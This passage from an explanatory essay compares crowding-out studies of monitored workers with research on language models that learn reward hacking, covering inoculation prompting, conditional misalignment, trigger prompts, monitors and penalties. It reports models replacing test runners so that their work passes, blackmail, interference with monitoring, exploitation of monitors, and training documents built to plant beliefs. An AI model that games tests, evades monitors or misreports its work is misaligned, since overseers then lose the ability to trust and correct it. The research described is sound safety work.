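For the advance version, Jose and Stastny finetuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents and an equal amount of ordinary text before any reinforcement learning. The documents portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how the industry had come to embrace reward hacking.

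The model came to express this belief in answers to direct questions, in tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, and in a four-turn debate with another model that argued against the belief. It also approved of its own cheating more than the original Llama did, even when the original was told in its prompt that only the grading script mattered.

Reinforcement learning on the same problems nevertheless made the model more misaligned. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, above every run of the ordinary cheating models, and it did worse on average on all ten measures. The model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how cheating would affect it.

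Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning began. The documents alone raised the blackmail measure, which is not in the table, from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny cannot fully explain why.

| Average of the other nine measures | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

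When the document-trained model practised on a version of the problems without the flaws, it reached only 0.334, so most of its rise came from learning to cheat. The table also shows that, outside the blackmail scenario, which critics have called unrealistic, the ordinary model did little harm that an inoculation prompt could prevent.

Inoculation prompts still worked on the document-trained model, although the one about the grading script worked unreliably. Much the same message therefore helped when it was given as an instruction, but not when the model was trained on documents containing it.

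#### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which hack their rewards also tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. Learning to cheat made a Llama model trained on these documents markedly more consequentialist, but did not change the ethical reasoning of a Llama model that had not been trained on them. Llama had no earlier association between reward hacking and consequentialism for the documents to override. It probably did associate cheating with bad character, after pretraining on thousands of times more text than the new documents contained. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents even strengthened that association.

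They tested only one model and one set of problems, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A company that trains on far more text about its model's values might succeed. The distinction between old and new associations is loose, as they acknowledge, because documents that link cheating with helpfulness also create a new association.

Another possible explanation is that the documents approved of something different from what the model did. The magazine article praises systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it. In reinforcement learning, the model used the loopholes without necessarily reporting them, so it could have learned the article's message and still treated its own conduct as wrong. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model approved of its cheating when asked about it. Documents that approve of the exact tricks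 available would make a fairer test, and Jose and Stastny suggest that a more specific collection might have worked better.

Prompts may need to be specific as well. In the earlier *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), Jose found that more complex traits needed more detailed instructions. In one case, the only effective instruction borrowed heavily from the prompt he had used to generate the bad examples. A developer who knows only roughly what might go wrong could not write such an instruction.

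### Permission or just a different prompt

Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the open models they tested. Those models became misaligned only inconsistently after learning to hack, so there may have been little misalignment for the prompt to prevent. Even so, developers cannot assume that Anthropic's success will carry over to other models.

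Riché and Warncke (2026) question the successes in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may learn to behave in the new way only when it sees that sentence. Researchers who delete the sentence before testing will then find less of the behaviour, whatever the sentence said. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation and looked for it in seven experiments modelled on earlier work.

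As a check, Riché and Warncke replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant text, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." One irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment. With the harmless cheating examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, training with one stock system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce it. They also rephrased the inoculation prompt many times, so that the model had no fixed wording to learn. This removed most of the prompt's benefit with the cheating examples and all of it with insecure code.

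Conditionalisation can suppress good behaviour too. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French and playfully, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. But in their version of the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both traits appear more often in new settings. They used fairly weak models, with one training run per condition, and could not determine how much of inoculation's usual benefit comes from conditionalisation.

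The change of prompt between training and testing is unlikely to explain all of the protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and that inoculation outperformed placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was still present during the test.

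Jose and Stastny's experiment also suggests that the wording itself has an effect. Their ordinary cheating models trained with a long fixed prompt describing the two tricks, and the misalignment tests used quite different prompts. If changing the prompt were enough to protect a model, those models should have been protected about as well as the ones whose prompt also permitted cheating.

### When the context returns

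A model that has learned to misbehave only in a certain context may do so again in similar contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, in which a model passes ordinary tests but becomes broadly misaligned when the prompt resembles its training.

The closest case to permission in the work of Dubiński and colleagues involves users who ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on such requests seemed well behaved. Dubiński's team confirmed this for GPT-4.1, but when they surrounded ordinary questions unrelated to code with similar wording about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o, which had the same training, was only 0.3 per cent.

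The triggers can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without a system prompt, models trained without this instruction gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, while most models trained with it rarely or never did. When the instruction was restored, the models trained with it gave his name almost every time. Some also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters." In another experiment, models that had learned insecure code as a "malicious, evil assistant" became misaligned when the system prompt merely called for truth-seeking.

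These models learned by imitation, so the results may overstate the problem for models trained by reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when a model trained on answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to follow an instruction to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. When that instruction was restored, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own lies, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Written reasoning also seemed to help. On a similar task, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the restored instruction was 18.4 per cent after ordinary training and 3.1 per cent when the training answers included the reasoning behind each lie. Anthropic's training has both features, so its models may be less affected, but Dubiński and colleagues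 did not test full reinforcement learning.

Other remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with ordinary ones, have the same weakness. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, its misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent in standard tests. It rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Conditional misalignment is therefore no reason to prefer dilution to inoculation.

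#### Predicting which prompts bring it back

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify dangerous prompts. They trained two Qwen models on five sets of bad advice, again with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the instruction restored.

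For each of many other prompts $t$, they measured how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity in training:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big)$$

$h(q,t)$ is the pattern of activity just before the model starts to answer question $q$, and $\mu$ is the average pattern over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. Averaging over a set of questions $Q$ reduces the influence of any single question.

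The rank correlation between this score and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning was less strongly correlated, at 0.67 and 0.51. The gap was wider when Kwon and colleagues inoculated models against writing in capitals. The correlation for internal similarity was then about 0.9 in both models, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation, presumably because an instruction to avoid capitals reads much like an instruction to use them.

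The evidence is correlational, so it does not show that internal similarity causes the behaviour to return. A developer would still need to think of a prompt before scoring it, but she could score thousands of prompts from real users without judging the answers.

#### An invented word as the context

Ordinary users may accidentally write something that resembles an inoculation prompt. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by using a marker that appears nowhere else, a new word they added to the model's vocabulary. Because a new word has no meaning to a model at first, they began by training a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about it. In these documents, the marker denoted a quarantine mode, and AI systems behaved badly in that mode and normally outside it. They then trained the model to give risky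 medical, financial and sporting advice, with the marker in every system prompt.

The first row below shows the results of tests without the marker. In the next three rows, the prompt said in ordinary English that the model was in some other mode. The last row is for a model trained with similar system prompts but without the documents or the new word.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
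|---|---|---|
| Marker model, no cue | 21% | 17% |
| Marker model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Marker model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Marker model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Model without the documents, no cue | 49% | 41% |

The marker more than halved misalignment, but the phrase "quarantine mode" brought most of it back. Ordinary inoculation prompting, using 64 rephrased versions of the prompt, prevented risky advice better than the marker did and prevented wider misalignment about as well. Its success with so many versions suggests that its effect does not depend on one fixed sentence.

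In reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, the marker was more reliable than inoculation prompting. All runs with the marker stayed near zero, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. The marker was less reliable than inoculation prompting when the training also rewarded following detailed formatting instructions. The method was also hard to tune. It didn't work reliably on a smaller model, had mixed results on a larger one, and became less effective when O'Brien and colleagues used six times as many documents.

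O'Brien and colleagues' documents helped, whereas Jose and Stastny's made matters worse. One difference is that the first set gave meaning to a new word, which fits the idea that new associations are easier to form. Another is that the word appeared in training but not afterwards. Jose and Stastny's documents gave the model no such sign that cheating belonged to a particular setting. Some of the benefit seems to come from the change of setting alone. Documents that gave the word only harmless effects, such as making the model relate everything to baking, still reduced misalignment, though by less.

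If developers know which prompt triggers the remaining misalignment, a further round of training may remove it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero in three models, and paraphrases of the prompt also triggered less of it. These models had been trained on bad advice, so whether the method works after reward hacking is an open question.

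### Permission compared with penalties

Developers can also discourage the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model practised programming problems and could pass by replacing the function that tested its code. It tried this in about 0.1 per cent of attempts before training, and after training with no safeguard it cheated on 79 per cent of the test problems.

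Penalising every detected hack brought the hacking rate back to about zero when the monitor made no mistakes, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the loophole. Discarding the hacked attempts worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.9 per cent. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection. Its results varied widely between runs, and the model lost some programming skill. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) extends the comparison to medical conversations in which flattery earned part of the reward. Its best methods also kept hacking low without reducing performance, though results again varied between runs and depended on the monitor.

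Real monitors make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts are hacks and a monitor judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 90 hacks but also flags 90 of the 900 honest attempts, so half of the penalties fall on honest work. In *Steering RL Training*, less accurate monitors led to worse programming, especially when they triggered penalties. But a less accurate monitor could still prevent more hacking. Models hacked in 15 per cent of tests on average with an artificial monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time. They did not hack at all with a monitor that read the model's internal activity and was right only 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it also picked up early signs of cheating. Some models learned to exploit a monitor's weaknesses.

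Inoculation does badly in this comparison partly because the comparison measures hacking and programming skill, not wider misconduct. Kohonen argues that inoculation limits how far bad behaviour generalises and is the wrong tool for reducing reward hacking itself. Consistent with this, Jose and Stastny's inoculated models kept cheating but did not become more misaligned elsewhere. Inoculation can also suppress a bad habit without teaching a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims about arithmetic rarely learned to correct those claims.

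A developer might want to penalise the hacks she can detect and use permission to limit the harm from those she misses. Doing both could backfire, because a model that is asked to cheat and then penalised for complying learns to disregard its instructions. Telling the model only that passing the tests is enough, without asking for a hack, would reduce this conflict. Jose and Stastny's prompt about the grading script does roughly that, but it was the less reliable of their two prompts on the model trained with documents.

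## Where workers and trained models are alike and where they differ

Metered clerks and language models can both get good scores by cheating, but researchers have studied them differently. In most worker studies, researchers vary how closely someone monitors one task, while in the model studies they reward cheating on one task, and in both cases they then examine other conduct. The students in Magdeburg returned their coins late without having cheated on the sorting, and none of the model experiments tests whether distrust makes a model behave worse. Research on whether breaking one rule leads people to break others is therefore a closer match for emergent misalignment than research on crowding out.

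| | Metered workers | People who can cheat | Models that learn to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the change | Someone's decision to check or control them | A chance to profit, or another person's example | Training that rewards or demonstrates cheating |
| What it spreads to | Lateness, carelessness, smaller gifts | Mainly similar rules, on tentative evidence | Other tests and, in some models, framing a colleague or interfering with monitoring |
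| Who is affected | Some workers, often the more willing | Some people, while others stop or make amends | Some models and some training runs |
| Whether it lasts | Sometimes, as with hand washing | Little sign of it once the temptation shrinks | It can return when a prompt resembles the training |
| What permission does | Tolerance can win goodwill, in case studies | No randomised test | Often limits the spread while the cheating continues |

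The first two columns may have more in common than the table suggests. Williams's *Reinforcement, behaviour constraint, and the overjustification effect* describes a theory that crowding out is itself a change in self-perception, where people come to see the reward or constraint as their reason for working. On that theory, effective rewards should do more damage than ineffective ones, but Williams's review of the experiments suggests the opposite.

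Training also changes every copy of a model at once, whereas an insurer that meters 100 clerks will get a range of reactions. The result can still vary from one training run to the next, as it did with the smaller Olmo model. But a developer, unlike an employer, can test a model before release and go back to a saved version if it turns out badly.

### Judging character by conduct

The best-developed argument for the parallel is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). The paper proposes that training after pretraining settles the character of the assistant that users talk to, and that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. Self-perception theory describes people in much the same way.

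Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version in which training works like Bayesian updating, though they think it is somewhat too strong. For a good and a bad character, it says

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{cheat})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{cheat})}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{cheat}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{cheat}\mid\text{good})}$$

Suppose the bad character starts with a probability of 1 per cent and cheats unprompted 60 per cent of the time, while the good one does so 2 per cent of the time. One example of cheating multiplies the odds of the bad character by 30 and raises its probability to 23 per cent. If the instructions ask for cheating, the bad character might cheat 90 per cent of the time and the good one 80 per cent. The same example then multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the probability to about 1.1 per cent.

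Permission also seems to have a limit. With the invented numbers, forty requested cheats, each counted as fresh evidence, would raise the probability of the bad character to 53 per cent. A strict Bayesian would count each example only once, but training updates the model on the same example in every pass. Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues mentions that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened inoculation.

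The same calculation gives a less alarming result for a clerk. She has a lifetime of other evidence about herself, so she might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and one unexcused cheat would raise it only to about 3 in 1,000. This may be one reason researchers have found so little sign of a general slippery slope in people. The formula also leaves out her interest in thinking well of herself.

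If the persona account is right, a model that becomes misaligned might also describe itself differently. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' moral self-ratings changed after harmful training and again after corrective training. But the ratings of models trained on trivia moved in the opposite direction from those of models trained on code, which is hard to reconcile with both groups having taken on the same villainous character.

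### Would permission work on people?

In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that any mind, human or artificial, that learns to do what it sees as wrong in one place will learn to do wrong everywhere, and that the remedy is to stop the act from counting as wrong. He therefore expects inoculation, which does this, to generalise, "including generalizing to humans", although not fully to a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

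Mowshowitz offers no human experiments, and existing ones only partly support him. In Berlin, people who had seen someone cheat and could then cheat at dice themselves crossed more red lights, as he would predict. But most of the sellers who had lied for €30 stopped lying when the stakes fell, and the gypsum workers ignored the smoking rule while supporting the other safety rules. He could reply that the sellers saw lying as part of a game and that the workers' managers tolerated smoking. He may be right, but with such explanations almost any result would fit his view, unless researchers find out beforehand which acts people regard as wrong.

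Workers, unlike trained models, may also remember a permission after it is withdrawn. A developer deletes the inoculation prompt before release, and the model starts each conversation with no record of it. If a manager withdraws permission to skip the second reading, clerks who remember having it may keep skipping, as the Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine ended.

A closer human equivalent would be an exercise with a clear end. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to a school play, in which a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully. An insurer could likewise pay its clerks to spend a day finding ways to fool the file counter. By Mowshowitz's argument, this should not make them dishonest, but it would teach them the tricks. The model experiments give reason for caution, because Jose and Stastny's inoculated models cheated as much as the others.

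Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that developers can call cheating acceptable in a game-like exercise but not on a task where the result matters. An OpenAI employee who posts as Vie replied that people should be able to verify crucial tasks another way. Mowshowitz sides with Habryka, because an agent trying to get the best possible evaluation may look for ways to fool whoever verifies its work. The same limit applies to the insurer, which can let clerks skip a redundant check but cannot make it acceptable to reject valid claims unread.

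In the experiments, giving models permission to cheat on tests reduced other misconduct that nobody had permitted. This contradicts the claim by one of Mowshowitz's readers that inoculation would work only if developers called every bad act good. Developers do still have to know roughly which bad act the training will reward.

Partial permission may be harder to give to a model than to a clerk. Scientific American describes experiments in which researchers told people and a language model to cheat partially. The model sometimes handled this nuance poorly and behaved more dishonestly than the people. By contrast, the workers at the gypsum plant knew exactly which rules nobody enforced.

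Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a different kind of tolerance. Developers would try to ensure that a model that learns to hack acquires harmless reward-seeking traits rather than a desire for power. They could then reduce hacking during use by satisfying those traits. Managers at the French engine factory did something rather like this when they let skilled workers make ashtrays and scale models, a fairly harmless outlet. The proposal is tentative, and although the factory shows that such an outlet can last for decades, it doesn't show that the outlet prevented anything worse.

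### Cheating without a change of character

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, provide the most direct evidence against a general link. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of coding tasks with flawed tests, without telling the models about the flaws. Both models learned to cheat. One trick was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game.

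Yet their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before the training. Both models are susceptible to emergent misalignment, since they developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples instead.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the opposite of inoculation. They told models that had already learned to cheat that cheating was evil and that they must never do it, but kept rewarding it. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models became no worse in other ways. Mowshowitz's argument implies that cheating against such an emphatic ban should have been especially corrupting. Yo Shavit, whom he also quotes, warns that a model rewarded for something other than what it was told "will learn you're its adversary". The experiment showed no sign of either effect, but it is a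 weak test because the models had practised cheating for a long time before the ban and never mentioned the ban in the transcripts.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new disposition. A clerk can likewise discover that the software counts a file as closed when she opens and shuts it, and use this without drawing any conclusion about herself.

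*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that when new examples contradict a model's earlier training, the model infers from them how its trainers now want it to behave, and applies this generally. Similarly, the retail apprentices seem to have inferred from a cash bonus that the company regarded absence as normal. This account would also explain why telling a model it is a "malicious, evil assistant" can protect it about as well as permission does. Either instruction gives a reason for the bad examples that applies only while the instruction is present. As evidence that the change is shallow, the essay cites a finding that 120 corrective examples brought misalignment back to zero.

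*RL creates split personas* makes the related argument, without new experiments, that a model given enough reinforcement learning adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in a given context, so it may cheat flagrantly in one setting and seem well behaved in another. Conditional misalignment is consistent with this. So is Anthropic's finding, reported by Mowshowitz, that ordinary safety training made its cheating models behave well in chat but not in more complex tasks. People also change with the setting. Many of the participants in Garrett's study cheated constantly when it paid them but not when it cost them money. But a clerk remembers in one setting what she did in another, and can feel guilty about it or make amends.

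### Resentment has no tested counterpart

The explanations that best fit the coin job and the minimum-effort game involve a person's reaction to distrust. Marks and colleagues predict something similar in models. If a model portrays its assistant as a humanlike character who believes that people have mistreated it, the model may also portray that character as resentful, and the assistant might sabotage its developer's work. They derive this prediction from their theory and have not tested it. Because of this risk, they suggest treating the assistant well, whether or not it has any experiences.

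*Outraged AI* (2025) describes the closest experiment. Language models watched one player divide 30 points with another and could give up some of their own points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished unfair divisions, and the paper reports that they gave emotion priority over the points they would lose. But the unfair divisions hurt another player, and nobody had distrusted or controlled the models.

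Evidence is mixed on how models respond to being told that someone is watching. In *Truthgate* (2026), coding agents cheated less when told that a person would review their work, that the session was recorded, or simply that they should not cheat, with no visible harm to their honest work. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found almost no effect on whether models disclosed a hint they had received. They mentioned it in 21.8 per cent of trials when told that someone was observing their reasoning, and in 20.7 per cent otherwise.

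A researcher could look for resentment by giving two groups of models the same tasks and monitor but different reasons for the monitoring. One group would read that the developer did not trust them, and the other that the developer was checking the tests for faults. If the first group did worse on unmonitored work, the result would resemble Schnedler and Vadovic's, in which agents minded a required minimum less when it might have been meant for a computer.

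### Running crowding-out experiments on models

Nobody appears to have published a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game with language models as the agents. The closest experiments study incentives. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, then do the tasks. They offered a $1,000 reward in some prompts, threatened punishment in others, and said in others that effort was pointless.

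Offers of money and threats raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose a task. Telling models the work was meaningless or futile reduced their effort and the quality of their answers, but encouragement had no consistent effect on performance. *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tested 23 models on eight tasks, found that verbal offers of money made no difference to performance.

One result from Nahum and colleagues looks like crowding out. In Mistral 7B, a small model, offering money raised reported motivation before the task and lowered it afterwards. However, with ten kinds of prompt and five models, one or two unusual results are likely by chance. The experiment also lacked the crucial step in Deci's puzzle study, which was to give the students free time after the payment ended. A model normally begins a new conversation with no memory of the last one, so to add this step,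 researchers would have to offer and withdraw the reward within a single conversation or build both stages into training.

A model's ordinary behaviour in economic games would make an experiment on control hard to interpret. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) found that off-the-shelf models cooperate too much and respond too little to incentives. A model that gave 40 points whatever the rules might look committed when it was only insensitive to payoffs. According to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models also repay trust differently from people when a trust game is repeated. This difference matters because many of the agents in Amherst seem to have been rewarding principals for trusting them.

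Models may also have read about the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. GPT-OSS 120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task. It followed the group 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment, and 39 per cent when the prompt named it but replaced the lines with invented symbols. Two Llama models almost never conformed either way. Naming the experiment may have led GPT-OSS to act out the known result, or the model may have treated the name as an instruction.

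Even without a label, a model can copy human preferences from its training text. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), 37.5 per cent of model agents followed people's subjective preference for one currency over another when they lost nothing by doing so.

A careful control experiment would therefore leave out the name, use an unfamiliar story and compare a minimum chosen by the principal with the same minimum fixed by the rules. If models gave less only when the principal had chosen the minimum, they would have reproduced the human pattern. The result could not show whether anything like hurt pride caused it, since a model trained on enough text about proud employees might behave the same way. An insurer that used models to write its letters would still have reason to care, because it would lose the same amount of effort either way.
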